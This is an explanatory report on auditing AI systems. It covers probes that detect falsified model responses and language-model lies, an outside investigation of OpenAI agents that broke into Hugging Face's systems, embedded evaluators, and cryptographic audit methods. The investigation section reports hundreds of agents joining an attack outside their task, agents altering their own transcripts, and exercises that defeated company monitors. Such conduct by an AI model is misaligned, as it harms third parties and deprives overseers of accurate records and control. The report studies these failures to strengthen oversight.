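The second task was to catch a developer that lies to the auditor. Suppose an auditor sends a lender the details of an applicant whom the lender's model would refuse. The lender finds a very similar applicant whom the model would approve with about the same confidence, and sends back the model's response to that applicant instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small models. For each query, they gave the probe one honest response and one falsified response, separately, and tested whether it could classify each correctly.

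The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), as for Epic's sepsis model. Here, the AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one.

Probes that saw only the yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of their size or number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Adding access to the number behind the decision raised the average score by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by 0.06, the middle one hardly at all, and the first by 0.05. The first hidden layer is computed directly from the input, so it probably retains details of the real applicant that later layers discard.

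Those gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable, although the average includes probes with very little data. Extra queries helped once the probe had access to the model's internals, but only up to about 100 per model.

A black-box auditor has other ways to catch a lender that sends false answers, such as submitting the same applicant twice under different names or comparing the answers with decisions that real customers received. The probes evaluated each response separately, so they could do neither. However, the simulated developer used a simple deception, returning real activations that belonged to the wrong input. A developer that built a second, fairer model for the auditor could run it on the right input and return matching activations, and a probe of this kind would probably not detect the substitution.

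### Detecting a model's lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The models had judged whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

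The table gives average AUC scores. The lowest is calculated from the improvement that Goyal and colleagues report.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one trained on 30 times as many transcripts with no access to hidden layers. Almost all of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger also helped little.

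The results varied by model, however. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which access to deeper layers kept helping and extra transcripts could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. These included cases where a model denied knowing something when a user revealed a harmful purpose, changed its usual answer under pressure, or contradicted its own description of itself in a game. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For answers that changed under pressure, Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing.

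Training on more than about 560 transcripts usually lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies. Access to hidden layers also lowered the scores for answers that changed under pressure. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lies for another reason. This matters for audits because an auditor can easily collect examples by telling a model to lie, but a regulator would be worried about lies the model wasn't told to tell.

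### What an auditor can trade away

These results suggest when an auditor who is refused one kind of access can accept another instead. An auditor measuring a fairness gap can give up access to the model's internals in exchange for more queries, because the smallest gap the auditor can reliably tell from zero falls from about 14 percentage points with 100 people in each group to 1.4 points with 10,000. Access to activations with a cap of 200 queries would be almost useless for this purpose.

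For lie detection, an auditor could ask to see only one hidden layer, which would expose less of the model's design than full access. No number of yes-or-no answers would have helped the probes spot falsified ones. An auditor who suspects the company of sending false answers should therefore not accept a higher query limit in place of seeing inside the model or verifying the answers some other way.

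The auditor and the developer would need to agree on what the audit is meant to find out before they could bargain sensibly over access. An auditor who gives up access to the model's internals in exchange for what it needs to measure fairness may later find signs of deception and be unable to investigate them.

The experiments give a first, inexact guide to such trade-offs. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with only five inputs each. The researchers trained the probes for those tasks on more than 1,000 other models whose true gaps or falsified answers were already known, a collection no real auditor has. Goyal and colleagues' charts of the trade-offs show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, but an auditor would not know which run was best. Other methods might achieve more with the same resources. The researchers did not test access to weights, training data, documents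 or logs, any of which might change the trade-offs.

In the fairness task, "data" meant queries drawn at random from a fixed pool, with no interference from the developer, and the true gap was the gap in the population behind that pool. An auditor of a hiring program can invent any number of applicants but doesn't know how closely they resemble the real ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues audited a Californian model with data from other states, and more queries of the same kind would not have corrected the result. Even AL3 would not solve this problem, because it covers the model and how the developer built and tested it but includes no records of the people who use the model or of what it told them.

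## How much do outside evaluators of frontier AI see in practice?

Outside evaluators have mostly tested frontier models through an external interface before release, according to GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Its first author, Jacob Charnock, also worked on the three access levels. During 2026, several companies also let evaluators read internal records, and some invited them into their offices. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, has done much of this work.

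### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

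OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These included which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The investigators could not ask whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had led to it, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

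On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 *transcripts*, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning during a task. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a sensible way to study how the break-in happened, but it would exaggerate the share of agents that took part, because it left out agents that did not. After the investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main communication channel. Allowing for overlap, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

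The investigators also tested how complete the new data were by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, since by the rule of three, up to 3% of all the messages could lack a transcript even if all 100 sampled messages had one. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. As with the lender's missing files, a gap of 10% could shift any percentage calculated from that activity by at most ten points.

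This was enough to answer several of the questions. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI supplied all of this evidence, but it had no obvious motive to invent embarrassing records, so they are more credible than a flattering selection would be.

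### What the investigators could not find out

The team could not query the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could therefore read what the model had done but not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances.

They also had too little time to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of *tokens* (words or parts of words). They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. The copies produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to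 them. They checked what they could by hand but expected some errors to remain.

The agents themselves had altered parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations the team found were small and obvious, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

A month before the report came out, METR described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises those requirements, which are useful for assessing what the team received.

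| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What the team had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Transcripts covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
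| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August report is best read as an investigation of this kind.

### Why the investigators thought the redactions unimportant

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the team to publish only 30 of the agents' thoughts word for word, while the private version for OpenAI contained more than 100. It also removed some exact quantities and technical details about its systems, saying they were intellectual property.

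The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The three investigators could make this judgement because they had seen the material. They paraphrased many of the thoughts they could not quote and marked each paraphrase. In a passage where OpenAI had removed figures and methods, they wrote that the missing details did not matter for understanding the incident. None of the main findings depended on the exact length of a transcript or wording of a thought.

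The statement still allows for nontrivial redactions. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and the report marks where. Anyone judging whether the next model might behave the same way would want that context.

OpenAI could redact the report, and it also commented on drafts, which led the investigators to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They also knew that a report that was painful for OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

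### Was the investigation too limited to be worth doing?

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen a single episode from a longer series. According to the company, related misbehaviour had begun in training in May and continued after 13 July, when agents gained access to more of its infrastructure. Some critics thought it absurd to have one of the suspect models analyse the evidence. Others argued that a report is not independent if its subject can redact it and choose not to invite its writers back, and a few thought METR should have refused to take part on those terms.

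The report itself contains most of the facts behind these objections, since it lists what was out of scope and spends several pages on its own weaknesses. The best reply is that OpenAI continued after the first two days, when a company that wanted only a favourable headline could have stopped. It twice invited the team back, supplied broader data, and raised the limit on how fast the team could use its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. These changes improved the findings. On the third visit, for example, the investigators discovered that a term they had taken for a stage in a project was the name of an agent.

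If the investigators had refused to take part, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. But OpenAI allowed the return visits as a favour, and the terms gave the investigators no recourse if it had said no.

### Four companies in one report

METR had tried a different arrangement earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public evidence about how well the company could control them. METR reported that all four confirmed the models they shared represented the best they had at the time.

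METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry. According to METR, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR judged that the process gave evaluators more direct access and more editorial freedom than earlier processes had.

As in August, the companies controlled the evidence that readers saw but not the conclusions. The August investigation concerned one company and one incident, so readers know whose conduct each finding describes. The risk report covers a whole industry, which makes it harder to tell which developer has the weakest controls.

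Any company could also have withdrawn from the risk report at any point without a public note. That probably made it easier for companies to agree to take part, but it removed a source of pressure on them. A company that disliked its private report could have left without outsiders learning that it had ever taken part, and readers who don't know which companies were asked can't treat a company's absence as a bad sign.

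According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Each incident is evidence that such behavior occurs, but the total is a poor measure of how common it is, because the count presumably depends on what the companies had noticed and were willing to share.

### Testing whether a company's record understates the risk

In October 2026, METR proposed a form of alignment assessment that addresses this weakness. Evaluators first survey the company's own record of its models' misbehaviour, then test whether the record understates the risk.

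A company's record of misbehaviour contains only what its monitoring caught. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts from training, and its monitoring has flagged 40 of them for serious misbehaviour. Evaluators read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random and find four cases, none of them flagged. That suggests about 400 cases in the million, ten times as many as the monitoring flagged. An estimate based on four cases is rough, with a 95% interval of about 110 to 1,020, but even the lower figure is more than twice the company's count.

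If the evaluators had found nothing, the upper bound under the rule of three would still have been 300 cases. To find rare misbehaviour, evaluators can also search for particular kinds or set up situations designed to provoke it.

The second step requires much more access than the first, since evaluators who receive only the flagged transcripts cannot discover what the monitoring missed. An assessment that METR has since arranged with OpenAI illustrates the access needed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, and especially for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will have the monitoring records and the transcripts from training and testing, and will be able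 to query *checkpoints*, versions of the model saved during training. Within the agreed limits, METR will set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments.

There is reason to doubt that companies' records are complete. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. If an agent had exploited one of them, the company's list of incidents might not have included it.

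### Inviting evaluators to stay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September.

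The case for embedding evaluators rests partly on the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. But OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the incident, so a test before release would not have covered it.

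On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can read material too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and can report their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

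OpenAI moved more cautiously. Ten days after Altman's promise, it published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

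Two outside evaluators have published their terms in some detail. One is Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, which will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see selected tests, a large number of transcripts, and a handful of models with their raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for further access. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it expects a deeper assessment in early 2027.

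Transluce is allowed to publish findings only about models that OpenAI has released, though it will also see at least one unreleased model. If it found that an internal model behaved as badly as the one in July, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests without good cause.

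Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes a further rule that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said.

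Some safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation yet existed, and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

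The restriction on conversations matters because an evaluator can request a document only after learning that it exists, and employees are often the people who would mention it. Von Arx said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

### Deep access and independence

Evaluators who want to see more usually have to accept more conditions, and those who depend on a company's permission have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

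Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. But banks cannot send those supervisors away, because the law gives them a right to be there, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators voluntarily and can withdraw the invitations.

Outside evaluators can get independent funding more easily than independent access. Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment from OpenAI for its assessments, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation that examines AI companies from the inside depends on them for access, however well others fund it.

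An evaluator that refuses all of a company's conditions can publish freely but may learn too little to report much. Companies also have some reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

Evaluators could more easily combine independence with deep access if they had a legal right to that access, as the European Commission's experts do under the AI Act. Until then, much depends on the conditions they secure before they begin. The GovAI paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear process for escalating disputes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators may achieve little if their findings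 don't influence a company's decisions.

Apollo also wants each assessment to confirm or refute a specific safety claim. One claim it will examine at OpenAI is that models have never tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Apollo's conclusion will depend heavily on how much of that use it can search, because a single attempt would make the claim false.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the August investigators, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of checking. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't test that judgement or improve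 the methods behind it, so Cotra puts openness about evidence ahead of auditing.

### Matching the conclusion to the evidence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI assurance levels* to tell readers how far to trust an audit. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and has to take much of what the company says on trust. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and depends less on the company's word. The highest level calls for continuous checks that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

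The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, not the safety of the system. A reader should be less sure of excellent results from a first-level audit than of mediocre results from a third-level audit. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, by contrast, list what an evaluator may use. Access to a model's activations does not protect an evaluator from a company that supplies the wrong model.

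The August investigation seems to belong near the bottom of the scale. It was short, and the team checked the coverage of its transcripts but relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had removed anything from them. That is adequate for the finding that hundreds of agents took part in an attack, since OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate this, but much too weak to support a claim that no other such attacks had occurred.

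Embedded evaluators can raise the level by staying longer and following up on what they find, but time alone would not get them to the highest level. As long as OpenAI decided which transcripts Transluce's staff received, they would have to trust OpenAI about the rest, even if they stayed for years.

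## Can an auditor test real data without seeing it?

Embedded evaluators read a company's confidential records because they work inside the company. A company may reasonably refuse to let outsiders read millions of users' conversations on the same terms. But an auditor doesn't need to read the conversations to learn a failure rate or the gap between two groups. Remote analysis, secure enclaves, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs can each let an auditor test real data without seeing it.

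### Remote analysis

In *remote analysis*, the company keeps the records and the auditor sends it a program to run on them. The company first supplies *mock data*, invented records with the same columns as the real ones. The auditor writes the program, tests it on the mock data, and submits it with an explanation of what it calculates. The company's staff read the program, run it on the real records, and release the result if it reveals nothing about individuals.

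Mock data don't have to closely resemble the real data, because nobody draws conclusions from them. A mock file in which men and women fare equally does no harm if the auditor measures the gap on the real file. But a mock file can fail to reveal mistakes in the auditor's program. If the real file records a missing age as 999 and the mock file has no missing ages, the program will calculate the wrong average age, and the auditor may have no way to notice.

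OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software that lets outsiders analyse data without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. The trial was part of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. On a secure server, Dailymotion loaded a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly Dailymotion's algorithm recommended it. Outside researchers asked whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed their code before letting it run, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify such videos. Because the researchers never saw the data, the two sides avoided a long legal review. OpenMined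 ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

The method needs little extra computing power, but someone at the company has to read each program. An auditor who wants to follow up a surprising result must submit another program and wait. The company also learns what the auditor is looking for. If a program searches for particular words, the company could clean up the matching records before running it, much as Meta did with its Ad Library.

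Even approved results can leak private information. Suppose a lender reports that it refused eight applicants over 80 at one branch, and later that seven of them were men. Anyone who knows the only woman over 80 to apply there then learns that the lender refused her. To prevent this, the lender can withhold small counts or add the noise that differential privacy requires.

In this simple arrangement, the auditor has to trust the company to load the right records and run the program unchanged. The company can also reject any question. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's workflow had given owners this right in every deployment so far, and they argue that the law should compel companies to cooperate with important research. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already requires this of large platforms.

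### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read the data inside or alter the computation. An auditor and a company can each put their secrets into the enclave and take out only the result.

Both sides need to know that the enclave is genuine and runs the program they agreed on. They find out through *remote attestation*, which Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains roughly as follows:

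1. The processor calculates a *hash* of the program in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. The auditor sends the enclave a new random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved program, and checks that the random number is the one just sent. An old report would contain a different number.

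The auditor and the company then encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them.

OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied questions about biology. The enclave hid the model's weights from AISI and the questions from Anthropic, though Anthropic could read the code that put the questions to the model. Hiding the questions stops a developer from training its model on them. Once the model and questions were in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2, released in 2019, and both it and the questions were public, so the trial tested the procedure without risking any secrets.

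*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In its procedure, an enclave can first compress the model to fit the available memory and attest that the compressed version came from the full one. A second enclave then runs the auditor's tests and publishes the score, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Finally, users can talk to the model in an enclave and receive an attestation with each answer that links the answer to the model and its audit score.

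The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, in one of Amazon's enclaves and on ordinary machines.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

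The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Most of the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor, since Amazon's enclave could not use a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this figure matches their run without an enclave. By their own prices, the run with the enclave cost about 48 times as much. They expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, but such enclaves could not yet span several processors, which the largest models require.

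Compression weakens audits because a compressed model can behave differently from the full one. The full model answered 58.9% of the knowledge questions correctly and the compressed one in the enclave answered 51.4%, though part of the gap came from different settings for how much text each could process. Attestation can prove that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. If a developer deploys the full model, an auditor still has to show that the compressed model's safety score applies to the full one.

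Enclaves also require everyone to trust the hardware's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by observing patterns in encrypted memory. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but it would make a leak more likely, because one faulty enclave would be enough to expose the secrets.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes spot checks for models too large for an enclave. The provider trains or runs the model on its usual machines, divides the work into blocks, and gives the client hashes of the values that pass between them. An enclave later recalculates blocks that the client picks at random. By the rule of three, if the provider had tampered with 1% of the blocks, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The same number of checks would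 almost certainly miss a single altered block in a million.

### Secure multi-party computation

Sometimes no single organisation has all the data an audit needs. For example, an employer may know whom its hiring program recommended, while only a public registry has the applicants' sex on record. *Secure multi-party computation* lets the two calculate a result together without showing each other their records.

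The hiring program from earlier recommended 100 of 200 men and 35 of 100 women. For each applicant, the employer picks a secret random number, say 618, and prepares two messages. The first, for use if the applicant is a man, contains 618, and the second, for use if the applicant is a woman, contains 618 plus the program's decision, which is 1 if it recommended the applicant and 0 if not. The registry receives the message that matches the applicant's sex through *oblivious transfer*, a cryptographic procedure that hides the registry's choice from the employer and the other message from the registry.

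If the registry receives 619, it cannot tell whether that is 618 plus 1 or 619 plus 0. (The numbers wrap around at some large limit, as hours do on a clock, so that every message looks equally random.) When they have gone through all 300 applicants, the registry adds up the messages it received and the employer adds up its random numbers. The random numbers cancel, leaving a 1 for each woman whom the program recommended:

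registry's total − employer's total = 35

The employer also reveals that the program recommended 135 people, and the registry reveals that 100 applicants were women. That is enough to calculate the rates:

women's rate = 35 / 100 = 35%

men's rate = (135 − 35) / (300 − 100) = 50%

ratio = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

The test does not reveal any applicant's sex to the employer or any applicant's result to the registry. It requires only one short exchange per applicant.

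The registry still has to trust the employer to enter the program's real decisions, since a dishonest employer could enter a 1 for women whom the program rejected. To prevent this, the registry and the employer could run the hiring program itself as a joint computation that hides both its weights and the applicants' details, but this takes far more time and data traffic. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) collected figures from earlier systems. One needed 30 seconds and gigabytes of traffic to process a single image with ResNet-50, an image recognition model, and relied on both sides following the procedure. Another took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter language model, and checked for cheating by inserting test inputs at random.

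Training costs even more. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that training a small eight-layer image network with protection against cheating could require 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 in network fees.

Simpler models are easier to audit without seeing the data. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a method by Kilbertus and colleagues that lets a company and a regulator train a fair logistic regression together. Each client splits the record of their group into two random-looking parts, one for the company and one for the regulator. The regulator can later check whether the company's decisions match the jointly trained model. Neither part reveals a client's group by itself, but the company and regulator could combine the parts to learn every client's group, so clients have to trust them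 not to collude.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An employer could use one to prove that its disparate impact ratio is at least 0.8 while keeping the model, the applicants and even the exact ratio secret. The auditor has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not a hardware maker or a second organisation.

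The employer first makes a *commitment* by adding a secret random number to its file and publishing a hash of the two together. A commitment must be *hiding*, so that outsiders learn nothing about the file, and *binding*, so that the employer cannot later swap the file for another (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a simple file and check the guess against the hash.

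The employer's software then rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications. In many systems, it records every intermediate result in a polynomial, commits to the polynomial too, and proves its value at a few random points. A mistake anywhere in the calculation would produce the wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and each random point comes from a set that may contain more than 10^75. With a set that large, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10^69 of passing the check. The auditor can verify the proof in a fraction of a second, even if the employer took hours to produce it.

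Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZkAudit that applies this to training. The developer commits to its training data, proves that it trained the model on that data, and publishes a commitment to the finished weights. An outsider can then request any calculation on the data or the weights, and if the developer agrees, it returns the answer with a proof. The researchers estimated that checking 1,020 training images for resemblance to a copyright holder's work would cost $108. Finding out how a small film recommendation model would have behaved with different training would cost $8,456, because the developer would have to train it twice. ZkAudit reveals the model's design but not its weights.

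OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, proves that a company's decisions meet a limit on the demographic parity gap. It was designed to prevent a company from passing the audit with one model and serving customers with another:

1. The company commits to its model and a test dataset, and proves that the gap on that dataset is below the limit.
2. Each time the company decides a customer's application, the two exchange signed copies of the application and the decision. The customer sends the auditor a hash of both.
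3. The company later proves that the gap over all its recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor picks some decisions at random from each group. For each one, the company proves that the committed model made it and that the record matches the customer's hash.

If the company has misstated the gap by an amount e, and the auditor checks n decisions from each group, then

chance of catching the company ≥ 1 − (1 − e/2)^n

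With 3,800 checks in each group, a company that misstated the gap by one percentage point would go undetected about five times in a billion. This final audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop with a logistic regression model, but each customer waited about a quarter of a second. The auditor learns how many customers belong to each group but doesn't see any applications.

An earlier system, FairProof, instead checks whether a model treats similar people alike. It makes a new proof for each customer, which takes nearly four minutes for a model with 130 parameters, according to Franzese and colleagues. The table compares these systems with two others.

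| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One decision is fair | 130 | 236 seconds | Franzese and colleagues |
| OATH | The gap over all decisions is below a limit | 130 | 0.006 seconds per decision | Franzese and colleagues |
| OATH (estimate) | The same | 42.5 million | 9.7 seconds per decision | Franzese and colleagues |
| ZkAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 48 to 328 seconds | Waiwitlikhit and colleagues |
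| ZKMLOps | The committed model produced one output | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| ZKMLOps | The same | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| A language model | The model produced one token | 13 billion | Up to 15 minutes | Jin and colleagues |

OATH's times per decision are low because it spreads the time for a limited number of checks over all the decisions. Proofs have since become faster, and *FairZK* (2025) reports proving fairness 96 to 161 times as fast as OATH in the cases it compared.

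Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a system that manages the steps of a zero-knowledge audit and can use different proof programs. Its smallest model took about five microseconds to make a decision, and proving that decision took more than 100,000 times as long. Proving times were almost the same for image models with 0.4 million and 3.5 million parameters, which the researchers attribute to the software padding all these calculations to the same size. They ran each image model only once, so the figures are a poor guide to larger models. They recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits of single decisions, and methods that need less computation, such as proving a random sample, for a constant stream of decisions.

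Language models remain the hardest case. At 15 minutes per token, a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about five days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that a committed language model reaches a stated target on data the auditor chose. Its prototype measures the main operations in such a proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype proofs about training.

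### A correct calculation on the wrong data

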